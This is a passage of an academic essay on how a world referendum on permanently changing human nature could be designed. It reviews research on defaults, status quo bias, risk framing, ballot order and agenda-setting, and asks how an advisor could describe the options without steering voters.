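White and colleagues suspected that some of the variation depends on how long people have to decide. They gave participants ten cents and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity. Donating was the default for half of them, and keeping the money was the default for the rest. In three of the four experiments, they also randomly gave people either two seconds or unlimited time. The largest had 637 American participants. With unlimited time, 66 percent donated when that was the default and 64 percent when it was not. Pooling all their data, including pilot experiments, they estimated that with two seconds to decide, 78 percent donated when that was the default and 33 percent when it was not. With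 unlimited time, the estimates were 61 and 51 percent.

White and colleagues conclude that the advantage of a default is trivial or nonexistent when people have longer to decide. That was true of most of the individual experiments, but the pooled gap is still ten points, enough to decide many referendums. People given "unlimited" time took only about six seconds on average in the experiments that report it. Two earlier experiments, one on light bulbs and one on hotel amenities, lasted from about 20 seconds to five minutes and found that the time taken made no difference to the default effect. White and colleagues reply that neither included a short enough decision. This is a fair reply, but it suggests that the effect fades within the first few seconds. Nobody has shown that the remaining effect disappears when people have months to decide.

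Evidence from slower decisions outside the laboratory is mixed. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus accepted more often when the default was no vaccination (75 percent) than when it was vaccination (52 percent). But new employees had plenty of time to leave the pension plan, and most stayed. Perhaps people put off thinking about pensions, while a question about a child's vaccination gets their attention. A vote on human nature would presumably get attention too, so its default would probably influence voters less than the pension default influenced employees. It might even lead distrustful voters to choose against it. This is an extrapolation, since no experiment has involved a decision that is both permanent and shared by everyone.

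### When doing nothing also changes things

So far "doing nothing" has had a clear meaning, such as keeping the ten cents or staying out of the pension plan, but in the referendum it may not. Suppose more and more parents are already choosing genes for their children, and this will permanently change human nature within a century without any vote. "Stay as we are" could then mean keeping human nature as it is now, which would require somebody to stop the parents, or it could mean not intervening, in which case human nature changes anyway. Bostrom and Ord distinguish these two senses of "status quo", the current state of something and whatever results if nobody acts, which coincide only if nothing is already changing.

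"No" can also mean either never or not yet, and the difference matters. Suppose the full change has a 70 percent chance of being worth +100 and a 30 percent chance of being worth -200, compared with present life at 0. Waiting subtracts 5 from the outcome but reveals whether the change would be good, and people then adopt it only if it would be.

| Course | If the change is good (70%) | If the change is bad (30%) | Expected value |
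|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | +100 | -200 | 10 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | +95 | -5 | 65 |

If voters see only the first two rows, adopting looks better, with a score of 10 against 0. Waiting, in the third row, scores higher than both. Almost all of its advantage comes from avoiding the permanent mistake, and it would be worthwhile as long as the losses from waiting were no more than 60.

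One objection to waiting is that humanity might lose the good option in the meantime. If the probability of this is *q*, the value of waiting becomes 70(1 - *q*) - 5, which exceeds 10 as long as *q* is below 55/70, or about 79 percent. This risk therefore justifies haste only if it is very high.

Waiting may also not reveal the truth. If people have only a probability *r* of learning anything, and adopt the change anyway if they learn nothing, waiting is worth 5 + 60*r*. That is still better than adopting now if *r* is above one in twelve. The partial, reversible change may be a good way to wait, if what people learn from living with it applies to the full change.

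Drift weakens the case for waiting much more if it causes permanent harm than if it only removes the good option. Suppose waiting carries a probability *p* of drift that removes the good option and leaves humanity permanently at -200, and that adopting the change now would prevent this. Waiting is then worth 65 - 270*p*, which beats adopting now only if *p* is below about 20 percent. At an estimated 30 percent, adopting now would therefore be better, whereas waiting would be better if drift only removed the good option.

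An advisor can hide all this by choosing what to call the status quo, without saying anything false. If it offers "transformation" and "no transformation", many voters will hear the second as "never" and overlook the option of waiting. If it describes the status quo as "human life today", voters may not notice that human life is changing. If it describes the status quo as "where present trends lead", the full change may look like a rescue, even if those trends are slow enough to leave decades to decide. A fairer description would separate today's life from the expected result of not acting, and include whether voters can revisit a "no" and how likely they are to lose the chance to transform later.

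### The reversal tests

Voters may also prefer present life merely because it is present. Bostrom and Ord call this *status quo bias* when the preference is irrational. In their *reversal test*, someone who thinks that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall is asked whether lowering it would be good. If she says that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than anything a little above or below it. A quantity that can take many values has few such peaks, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were at one, and the burden is on her to explain why it is. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord would ask the US President's Council on Bioethics for the same kind of explanation, because it worried about much longer lives but did not want shorter ones either.

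People can sometimes meet this burden, and Bostrom and Ord consider four ways. Evolution may have tuned the quantity in question, as it probably did the size of the heart relative to the body, though for reproduction in ancient conditions rather than for good lives. The change may take more effort than it is worth, as a switch to metric units might in the United States, but the effort is temporary and the benefits last. The change may be too risky, but its unexpected effects could also be good, and greater intelligence might protect people from other dangers. Finally, a radically altered person may be a different person, so nobody now alive would benefit. Bostrom and Ord concede that this makes very large enhancements more problematic, but they point out that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up into rather different people.

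Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is meant to address all four replies together. In the test, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can exactly offset the damage by permanently raising intelligence, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison is about to vanish, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But if the higher level is welcome then, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong initial case for raising intelligence even if no poison had ever appeared. The argument works by switching between the two senses of status quo. People take the therapy to preserve the current level of intelligence, and later they accept a higher level because it is what will happen if nobody intervenes.

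Bostrom and Ord set moral constraints aside and compare only consequences, so their test cannot answer a voter who objects that poisoning people is wrong in a way that declining to enhance them is not. The people in the story also have years of experience with the therapy, which a public facing it for the first time lacks. But they learned only about its side effects, not about life at a higher level of intelligence, because the poison had cancelled the gain, so this difference is a weaker objection to the test than it seems. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord miss another way to meet the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose.

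The referendum looks like one of the harder cases. The test only works for a quantity that can go up or down. A longer life has an opposite, but it is not obvious what the opposite of a wholly new kind of mind would be. Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. The test also doesn't determine when to act. The voter in the example above can believe that the change is probably good, have no bias towards present life, and still be right to wait.

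If the advisor put the reversal test to voters, it would be asking only opponents of change to explain themselves. It could balance this by asking supporters whether they would vote to return to present life if everyone already lived the transformed one. A supporter who said yes might simply like novelty.

### Making everyone answer

Another approach is to have no individual default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied new employees who had to state whether they wanted to join a pension plan. Requiring a choice raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with a plan that people joined only by signing up. After three months, savings looked as they would have after thirty months under the sign-up plan. According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, Thaler and Sunstein favour a similar required choice for organ donation.

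Carroll and colleagues model the same decision and conclude that requiring an answer is best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things. Both conditions probably hold in the referendum. But Carroll and colleagues also find that financial illiteracy favours a default, because people who do not understand the options may choose badly when an answer is required. Every voter is in something like that position compared with the advisor. For pensions, a default chosen by a better-informed employer is a reasonable way to deal with ignorance. In the referendum, a default chosen by the advisor would let its choice replace the public's, and the purpose of the vote is to find out what the public wants.

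Requiring an answer can also record opinions that people do not have. When Virginia made people answer a question about organ donation, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided. A ballot that required a choice among the three options would have made those people pick one, and many would presumably have followed the order or the wording. An "undecided" box avoids this, but somebody must then set a default for how to count undecided answers and how to treat people who refuse to answer even when the law requires it.

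### Thresholds, quorums and expiry dates

Suppose again that 45 percent vote for the full change, 43 percent for the status quo and 12 percent for the partial change. If the largest share wins, the full change goes ahead. If an option needs more than half the votes, none wins and the result depends on the default. If the default is the status quo, the 43 percent get their way over the 45 percent. Under a two-thirds requirement, even a group of just over a third can keep the default in place.

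A high threshold thus protects whatever the rules treat as the status quo, which again may not be the present state of the world. In the case of the parents choosing genes, a rule that requires two-thirds to permit the practice lets 34 percent stop it, while a rule that requires two-thirds to prohibit it lets 34 percent keep it going until its effects are permanent. The value of waiting suggests that the higher threshold should apply to whichever course closes off more options, rather than whichever is less familiar. People can usually reverse a mistaken rejection of the full change later, but not a mistaken approval. Where drift is the more permanent danger, the same principle might call for a lower threshold for stopping it.

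A turnout quorum can give opponents of a change a reason not to vote. Suppose a vote counts only if half the electorate takes part, and that 30 percent favour the full change while 22 percent oppose it. If everyone with a view votes, turnout is 52 percent and the change passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 30 percent and the vote fails. Requiring some share of the whole electorate to vote "yes" removes this incentive, because an opponent gains nothing by abstaining. Scotland's 1979 referendum on creating an assembly set that share at 40 percent. About 52 percent of those who voted said yes, but they were only about 33 percent of the electorate, so the proposal failed. Under that rule, people who were ill, indifferent or unaware of the vote counted in practice the same way as opponents. This may be the right way to treat silence when a change is permanent, since it is hard to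 see how somebody who said nothing has consented, but voters should know about it beforehand.

A refusal that sets no date for another vote easily becomes permanent, so giving it an expiry date, such as ten years, keeps the question open. But repeated votes carry a risk when approval is final and refusal is not. Suppose the public does not want the full change, but each vote has a 10 percent chance of passing it because of wording, mood or accident. Over ten independent votes, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 percent. Yearly votes of the kind Rousseau imagined can correct an error only if the next assembly can undo what the last one did.

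If a single vote had a 10 percent chance of producing an accidental "yes" and errors were independent, requiring approval at two successive votes would reduce the chance to 1 percent for any given pair of votes. Using the same wording both times would make the errors less independent, so the advisor should word the second vote differently. Approval can also carry an expiry date, so that it lapses unless people renew it. For an irreversible transformation, that date has to fall before the change begins, because a later lapse could not undo the change, and the people voting on renewal may no longer have the values of those who approved it.

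## Reference points and descriptions of risk

Whatever the voting rules, the advisor must also describe what the full change might do to people. To do this, it has to choose a baseline for measuring gains and losses and a way of expressing uncertain outcomes that voters can use. Psychologists have studied the effects of both choices for more than forty years, mostly with hypothetical questions about disease and money.

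### The disease problem and its replications

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the certain outcome. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of these students chose the certain outcome. Tversky and Kahneman saw a common pattern in which people tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses.

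McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 90 lived through it, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. Of every 100 who had radiation, all lived through it, but only 77 were alive after one year and 22 after five. Some participants saw these survival figures, and others saw the matching numbers of deaths. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, by Tversky and Kahneman, reports that 18 percent of those who read about survival preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read about deaths. Radiation's advantage is that nobody dies during treatment, and people seem to be more impressed when this is described as cutting immediate deaths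 from 10 percent to zero than as raising immediate survival from 90 percent to 100. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

Later research has confirmed the disease result, but at about half its original size. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that across more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63 percent chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41 percent when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original. A more recent study varied the subject, the stakes, the probabilities and the order of the options, and found an average gap of about 26 points. The standardised effect is about d = 0.60, both in a large replication project that counted every result and in a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries. Correcting for publication bias did not shrink the estimate,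 whereas it nearly eliminated the average effect of nudges.

Another kind of framing is the choice between telling people what they will gain by acting and what they will lose by not acting. Meta-analyses find that this choice has small and mostly insignificant effects, around d = 0.10. An advisor that emphasized what voters would miss by voting no would therefore probably change few votes.

Experiments have also tested whether stating both frames removes the framing effect. In the original disease problem, the certain option, "200 people will be saved", doesn't mention the other 400. When Kühberger added that 400 would not be saved, the effect disappeared. DeKay and Dou compared 81 pairs of descriptions in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024) and concluded that such omissions explain only part of the effect. DeKay then ran a larger experiment,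 reported in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), in which 477 people chose between fully described options, and an effect remained.

Most of these experiments used written questionnaires, but the advisor might well talk with voters. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, put classic problems to 1,648 people through a chatbot and also found framing effects. Some of the biases they tested grew stronger after a mentally demanding conversation. That conversation was an artificial memory puzzle, but a thorough explanation of a permanent change to human nature would also be demanding. An advisor that adds detail to help voters decide may therefore make them more sensitive to its wording.

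### A longer life measured from two baselines

Tversky and Kahneman explain these results with *prospect theory*, the theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A *value function* gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. In the version that Kühberger quotes, a gain of *x* is worth x^0.88 and a loss of *x* is worth -2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which the following example leaves out.

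Suppose people now stay healthy until 80. The full change would raise this to 110 or lower it to 65, with equal chances, and refusing would leave it at 80. People who measure from 80 see a possible gain of 30 years and a possible loss of 15. But if the advisor has led them to expect 100 healthy years, refusing feels like a loss of 20 years, and accepting means a gain of 10 or a loss of 35.

| Reference point | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
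|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | ½ × (30^0.88 - 2.25 × 15^0.88) = -2.2 | 0 | Refuse |
| 100 years | ½ × (10^0.88 - 2.25 × 35^0.88) = -21.9 | -2.25 × 20^0.88 = -31.4 | Accept |

The possible lifespans are the same in both rows. Their average after the change is 87.5 years, so someone who valued every year equally would accept from either baseline. People who measure from 80 refuse because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. The usual explanation of the disease problem is that each further life saved or lost matters less than the one before. It doesn't depend on the heavier weight on losses, because each version contains only gains or only losses.

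With these numbers, the preference switches once the reference point passes about 82 years, so the advisor would not have to raise expectations as far as 100. Pointing out that people in some region already stay healthy until 83 could be enough, if voters took that as their standard.

Tversky and Kahneman note that the reference point is usually the state people have adapted to, but that norms, expectations and aspirations can also set it. It can also form without language. Kühberger describes an experiment in which starlings got used to receiving either one food pellet or seven, and then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Their choices showed a framing effect much like the human one. Similarly, people who had lived for years with the partial change might judge the full one from a different baseline, even if the advisor described it in the same words.

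The example is not a forecast. A meta-analysis of over 600 estimates puts the average loss factor at 1.955, but people who measure from 80 would accept if the factor were below about 1.84. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that the usual shape of the value function may not hold for ruinous losses, which could include losing 15 years of health or one's humanity. A study of several hundred clinic patients who made hypothetical choices between drugs provides some closer evidence. Most avoided risk when the outcomes were longer life or less pain, and took risks when the outcomes were shorter life or more pain.

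Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people choose the frame that best matches what they will feel afterwards. This favours a baseline of 80 if people who refuse the change will still regard 80 healthy years as normal. But a frame can also alter the later experience. Someone taught to expect 100 years may feel cheated by the 80 she would otherwise have enjoyed, so if an advisor raised expectations and people then voted against the change, it could have made their present lives worse. Asking what people will feel helps less with the full change, because they may have different values by then.

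### One risk stated in several ways

Voters also need to know about dangers that threaten everyone at once. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity is now 0.1 percent a year. The advisor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the full change would lower this yearly risk to 0.05 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it would raise it to 1.55 percent. The average risk for the first year after the change is then 0.2 percent.

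| Description | Present life | After the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the first year | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of getting through the first year | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Expected deaths in the first year, among 8 billion people | 8 million | 16 million |
| Chance of catastrophe within a century | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| Most likely yearly risk | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Yearly risk in the worse model | 0.1% | 1.55% |
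| Chance of catastrophe within a century in the worse model | 9.5% | 79% |

The advisor could truthfully tell voters that the change doubles the risk in the first year, or that it adds one chance in a thousand. It could also say that the change will most likely halve the risk, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of a future in which humanity probably won't last the century. A voter who heard only one of these statements would have little idea of the others.

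People often respond to proportions when the absolute amount is what affects them. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, 68 percent of people said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29 percent said so when the calculator cost $125. If voters treat risks as shoppers treat prices, "doubles the risk" will worry them more than "one more chance in a thousand", even though only the second phrase gives the absolute increase. But if everyone could be lost, one more chance in a thousand is not small, and the relative figure may be a useful warning.

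The period over which risk is reported also affects how large the added danger looks. The average risk doubles in the first year but rises by less than a third over a century, because catastrophe in the worse model becomes so likely over a century that it can't become much likelier, while the better model stays safer than present life throughout. Yearly figures can make a persistent danger look negligible, while a single figure for the century can hide a dangerous first decade. McNeil and colleagues found that people were more attracted to surgery when they read about life expectancy than when they read the chances of being alive at successive times. Life expectancy combines deaths during the operation with the years that survivors gain, which probably makes the early danger easier to overlook.

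Removing a risk completely appeals to people more than an equal reduction that leaves some of it. In one study, people found a vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20 percent to 10 more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as effective in half of cases. If pandemics made up half of the danger to humanity, an advisor could similarly describe a change that halves the danger as one that ends the threat from pandemics.

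Dividing a gamble into stages can also make an outcome seem more certain than it is. Tversky and Kahneman offered people a game with a 75 percent chance of ending immediately with nothing. Those who got through would receive either a certain $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, but they had to choose which before the game began. Seventy-four percent chose the $30. When other people were offered the same prospects as a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, only 42 percent chose the $30. The same mistake might make people more willing to accept a transformation described as "a difficult transition, followed by guaranteed good health for those who complete it."

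Words leave even more room for interpretation than numbers. One voter may think "unlikely" means 1 percent and another 20 percent. Small differences in grammar can also direct attention. In an example from Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford that Kühberger discusses, saying that "a few" passengers died in a crash makes people think of those who died, while saying that "few" died makes them think of those who lived.

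A single number is more exact but can give a false impression of agreement. The average of 0.2 percent matches neither of the advisor's models. A range of 0.05 to 1.55 percent shows the disagreement but leaves out that the advisor thinks the lower figure is nine times as likely as the higher one. Some people may also read a number as a minimum. David Mandel has argued that they take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions of the disease problem are not equivalent. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, considers it unclear whether this reading would make their choices rational. The advisor can avoid the ambiguity by writing "exactly", "at least" or "about".

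When a mistake would be permanent, the advisor should present the worst case prominently, and it should do so for both options. The table assumes that the risk in present life is known exactly, which is unrealistic. If the advisor gave the worst case for the full change and only an average for present life, the format would favour the status quo. Printing the whole table for both options would be fairer, though voters would still have to decide which row matters most.

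### A probability with no record behind it

A surgeon who says that 10 patients in 100 die can base that figure on past operations. Humanity has never gone through the full change, so the 10 percent that the advisor assigns to the worse model is a *credence*, meaning how strongly it believes that model is correct. Telling voters that the change goes wrong "in 10 cases out of 100" would suggest that the figure comes from a record of past cases, and no such record exists.

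The comparison with present life depends heavily on this credence. If the advisor put it at 3 percent rather than 10, the average risk in the first year after the change would be 0.095 percent, slightly lower than the 0.1 percent of present life. Voters have no direct way to find out which figure is better. They could check the advisor's record on other matters to see whether events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. A good record would be evidence that the advisor's probabilities are reliable, but mostly for more familiar events.

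Trying the partial change first could show how often some outcomes occur, such as illness or regret, but it would provide much less evidence about a danger that arises only when everyone has changed. The advisor should therefore separate figures based on counts from those that express its own judgement, and explain what evidence would lead it to revise the latter. Otherwise a voter may trust its estimate of the chance that humanity will end in the same way they would trust a hospital's death rate.

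### Survival, replacement and death

"Ninety percent survive" and "ten percent die" are equivalent because everyone agrees about what it means to survive an operation. People may not agree about what it means to survive the full change. Suppose it would gradually replace people's brains with artificial parts, leaving them most of their memories but giving them very different aims. Two people who agree about every physical detail could still disagree about whether anyone survives. One, who thinks that people last as long as their memories do, could call this an enhancement that everyone survives. The other, who thinks that nobody can outlive her own brain, could say that everyone dies and that other beings take over their memories.

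The dispute also affects the lifespan example. Bostrom and Ord allow that a radically altered person may be a different person. If so, no voter will receive the "thirty more healthy years."

Framing research usually assumes *description invariance*, the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, argues that people applying the principle to real agents have neglected whether those agents recognise the descriptions as equivalent, and whether the things described count as the same. Many apparent framing effects may therefore not violate the principle. On this view, a voter who accepts "enhancement" but refuses "replacement" can be consistent if she thinks the two words describe different outcomes.

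Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, goes further and argues that people can sometimes rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions even when they know both describe the same outcome. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, replies that people who know this cannot limit their preferences to the framed versions, because they also understand the outcome in neutral terms. In the referendum, though, voters may disagree about whether different descriptions refer to the same outcome, so the case for treating their responses as rational is stronger than in Bermúdez's own examples and doesn't require his more controversial claim.

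An advisor that calls the result "survival" is therefore taking a side on a philosophical question. It may have excellent reasons, but it ought to state them openly so that voters can disagree. In its description, it could state which memories would remain, how aims would differ and what would happen to the body, and then explain why people disagree about whether this is survival. The ballot still needs a short name for the option, and even "the full change" is not quite neutral, because it suggests that humanity will still exist after changing.

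### When responding to a frame is rational

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue instead that framing effects occur because people learn something from a speaker's choice of words. Speakers are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something about the past from the phrase, even though "half full" is logically equivalent. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that word choice can also reveal a speaker's opinion. In one experiment, people gave a larger budget to a research team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie then asked other people to describe a team's record to a manager, and these people were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was impressive. If speakers generally do this, a manager who hears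 about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

This account justifies a framing effect only if the circumstances that lead speakers to choose a frame also justify how listeners respond to it. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established this for the disease problem. In that problem, both programmes are described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, so it is hard to see how a speaker could use the wording to recommend one over the other. The account also cannot explain the starlings' behaviour, since they had no speaker to interpret. It fits better when the advisor describes a single option, for example by counting the people who would benefit from the full change instead of those who would not.

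Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who show framing effects wish they didn't, but reported no data on this. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80 percent of patients or that 20 percent remain sick. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of wording. Hearing arguments for or against being influenced made no significant difference. The designers of a referendum therefore could not assume that voters would want the effect of the wording removed.

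McKenzie and colleagues also defend some framing effects in which the wording gives no information. They argue that a rational person may have gaps in her preferences. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. If he valued the two options equally, a slightly cheaper train ticket would settle the matter, but presumably it would not. He hasn't ranked them, so neither choice is a mistake, even if another description would have led him to the other one. Chwang objects in *Consent's Been Framed* that it is irrational for people's values to change with the words they have just seen. That is a good objection to someone whose values do change, but the student may care about both duties throughout, and the wording may only influence which one he acts on.

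Rational responses to wording would make the advisor's task harder. Even if it recommends nothing, voters who know how much it knows have good reason to search its words for an opinion, and they may infer one it did not mean to give. The advisor could also exploit this. If it described the full change in terms of survival because that wins votes, voters might conclude that survival was unusually likely when the advisor believed the opposite. Every sentence would be true, so a rule of truthfulness must also cover what listeners will reasonably infer. Choosing the wording at random would stop it from revealing the advisor's opinion, but voters who did not know the choice was random would still infer one.

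Many voters probably have no settled preference between present life and a life nobody has lived, and more facts may not help them form one. If wording then decides how they vote, nobody has made an error that the advisor could correct. The advisor could determine the result through its choice of wording even if every voter were rational, so showing that framing effects are rational does not show that consent given under a frame is valid.

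The advisor can reduce some of this influence by helping voters consider the reasons that a frame makes less prominent. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) found that frames influence which reasons people think of first. When experimenters changed the order in which people considered their reasons, the average framing effect fell from d = 0.92 to 0.39.

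## Order, agenda and the selection of true information

The order in which people see the options can influence them even if the wording stays the same. The advisor may also control the order of any votes and which facts voters hear. This is much more powerful than controlling the order of a list, because it can decide the result even when every voter reasons perfectly.

### The first item on a list

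Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, offered bubble gum to 207 adults at a Boston train station. The experimenter put two similar pieces on a clipboard, one just after the other. The first piece was chosen by 62 percent of people who had about a second to decide, compared with 51 percent of those who could think about it. In another experiment, 123 people spent 30 seconds looking at each of two teams or salespeople. In a timed sorting test, they linked whichever came first more readily with "better", but they stated no preference for it when asked. The pattern was the same when 31 people judged which of two convicts deserved parole.

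Pettigrew (2022) reports in *Nudging for changing selves* that the finding seems to replicate. But voters in a world referendum would have months rather than a second to choose.

Real elections are a closer comparison, and some American states draw or rotate the order of candidates, which makes the effect of position measurable. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, examined 118 races in three Ohio counties and found reliable effects in 48 percent of them. The candidate listed first nearly always benefited, by 2.5 percent on average. They suggest that voters look for reasons to support each candidate and tire as they go down the list. The effect was stronger when the ballot did not show parties, when the race had little publicity, and in counties where people knew less about politics.

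Researchers dispute whether ballot order matters in famous races. A study by Krosnick, Miller and a colleague found that George W. Bush did about 9.5 points better in California in 2000 where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, show that this gap was probably due to chance. California draws one random alphabet for each election and rotates the names through 80 districts. The districts that listed Bush first happened to have more registered Republicans. Ballot order cannot have caused that difference, because voters had registered before the election.

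Ho and Imai avoided the problem by pooling 473 candidates from elections between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, being listed first made no detectable difference to Democrats or Republicans. In primaries, where all the candidates have the same party label, it added about two percentage points. That was enough that order might have changed the winner in up to 12 percent of the races. Candidates for a nonpartisan office gained between 2 and 3.4 points.

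More recent studies also found that ballot order matters most in low-profile races. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 local elections in California and found that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 points. The gain was largest for obscure offices such as treasurer and clerk, and not significant for mayors. Darren Grant studied the 2014 Texas primaries and estimated that moving from last to first added nearly ten points in low-profile races, but much less in a few prominent ones (quoted in Gelman 2018).

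Order therefore matters most to people who have little else to base their choice on. The referendum would get more publicity than any race in these studies, which suggests that order would have a small effect. But it would have no party labels, and many voters may have only weak preferences about a way of life nobody has experienced. Even 1.5 extra points for the status quo, taken equally from the other two options, would reverse the 45–43 result in the earlier example.

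Refusing to put its favourite option first would not be enough to make the advisor neutral, because first place is not always best. Miller and Krosnick note that people who hear a list tend to choose the last item. They expect the last name on a paper ballot to benefit too when voters can think only of reasons against each candidate, which could easily happen with three frightening options. In an experiment in *Human–AI collaboration*, people who filled in a questionnaire before choosing between two AI agents tended to pick the first one they had met, while those who chose before the questionnaire tended to pick the second. An advisor that can predict such reversals can put its favourite in whichever position makes people more likely to choose it.

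### Three blocs and three agendas

Now suppose that no voter responds to order or wording. Each voter has a consistent ranking of staying as they are (S), the partial change (P) and the full change (F), and the public divides into three equal blocs.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | S | P | F |
| Gradual | P | F | S |
| All-or-nothing | F | S | P |

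All the rankings are reasonable. The all-or-nothing bloc, for instance, may think a half-changed humanity would be bitterly divided, which would be worse than changing completely or not at all.

The cautious and all-or-nothing blocs prefer S to P, so S beats P by two to one. The cautious and gradual blocs prefer P to F, so P beats F. The gradual and all-or-nothing blocs prefer F to S, so F beats S. This is a *voting cycle*, in which the majority's preferences are circular even though each voter's are consistent.

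If the public votes on two of three options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes picks the result.

| First vote | Final vote | Result if people vote for what they prefer | Result if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| S against P | S against F | F | P |
| P against F | P against S | S | F |
| F against S | F against P | P | S |

When people vote for the option they prefer, the one held back until the final vote wins. The last column shows what happens when they think ahead. In the first agenda, they can see that S would lose to F in the final vote, while P would beat F. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between F and P, so the two blocs that prefer P to F vote for P, and P wins. Thinking ahead changes which agenda leads to which result, but each of the three options still wins under one agenda.

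An advisor that could offer only two options would have the same power. A ballot with the status quo and the full change leads to the full change, one with the partial and full changes leads to the partial change, and one with the status quo and the partial change leads to the status quo. Any advisor has to leave out some possible futures. Adding options can also change the result. If the option with the most votes wins, the full change might beat the status quo by 45 percent to 43. But if the advisor added a second version of the full change and its supporters split 25 to 20 between the two versions, the status quo would win.

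With these rankings, a cycle arises whenever no bloc has half the votes, even if the blocs are unequal. The all-or-nothing bloc could be as small as 2 percent if the other two had 49 percent each. The 45–43–12 result used earlier would also hide a cycle if the 45 percent who favour the full change were the all-or-nothing bloc, the 43 percent who favour the status quo were the cautious bloc and the other 12 percent were the gradual bloc. The full change would win the most votes, although 55 percent of voters would rather have the partial change than the full change.

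In ordinary politics, a cycle is less of a problem than it looks because the losers can bring the matter up again. With three equal blocs, whichever option wins, two-thirds of voters will prefer a particular alternative. They can keep arguing for it if the winner is S or P, but if F wins, the two-thirds who preferred P have lost permanently.

No cycle can occur if nobody ranks the partial change last. That might be the case if everyone compared the options by how much change they involved and preferred those closer to their favourite. But the advisor's emphasis may affect how people rank the partial change. If the advisor dwells on the divisions that a half-changed humanity would suffer, it may create the all-or-nothing bloc that ranks the partial change last.

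Political scientists disagree about how often cycles happen. William Riker thought they were common enough to make the idea of a popular will suspect, and Gerry Mackie replied that the evidence was weak. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case and sees no solid evidence that public discussion eliminates cycles. Ingham also argues that cycles are much less troubling when citizens determine policy themselves than when they have only a limited role. The referendum falls between these two cases, since citizens cast the votes but the advisor may write the agenda.

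To find out whether there was a cycle, the organisers would have to ask voters to rank all three options, which would bring back some influence from the ballot itself. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* finds that some voters fill in their rankings in patterns that follow the page layout, which can affect results even when the order is completely random.

### From three options to any option

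"The full change" could also vary in how much it lengthens life, how much it alters people's aims, and how separate it leaves them from one another. Each option is then a point in a space with several dimensions, where cycles are much harder to avoid. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a chain of proposals usually connects almost any two points, with each proposal beating the one before it by majority vote. The theorem's assumptions are weak, mainly that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. It implies that somebody who controls the agenda can usually lead the public to almost any result, including one that every voter thinks is worse than some other available option.

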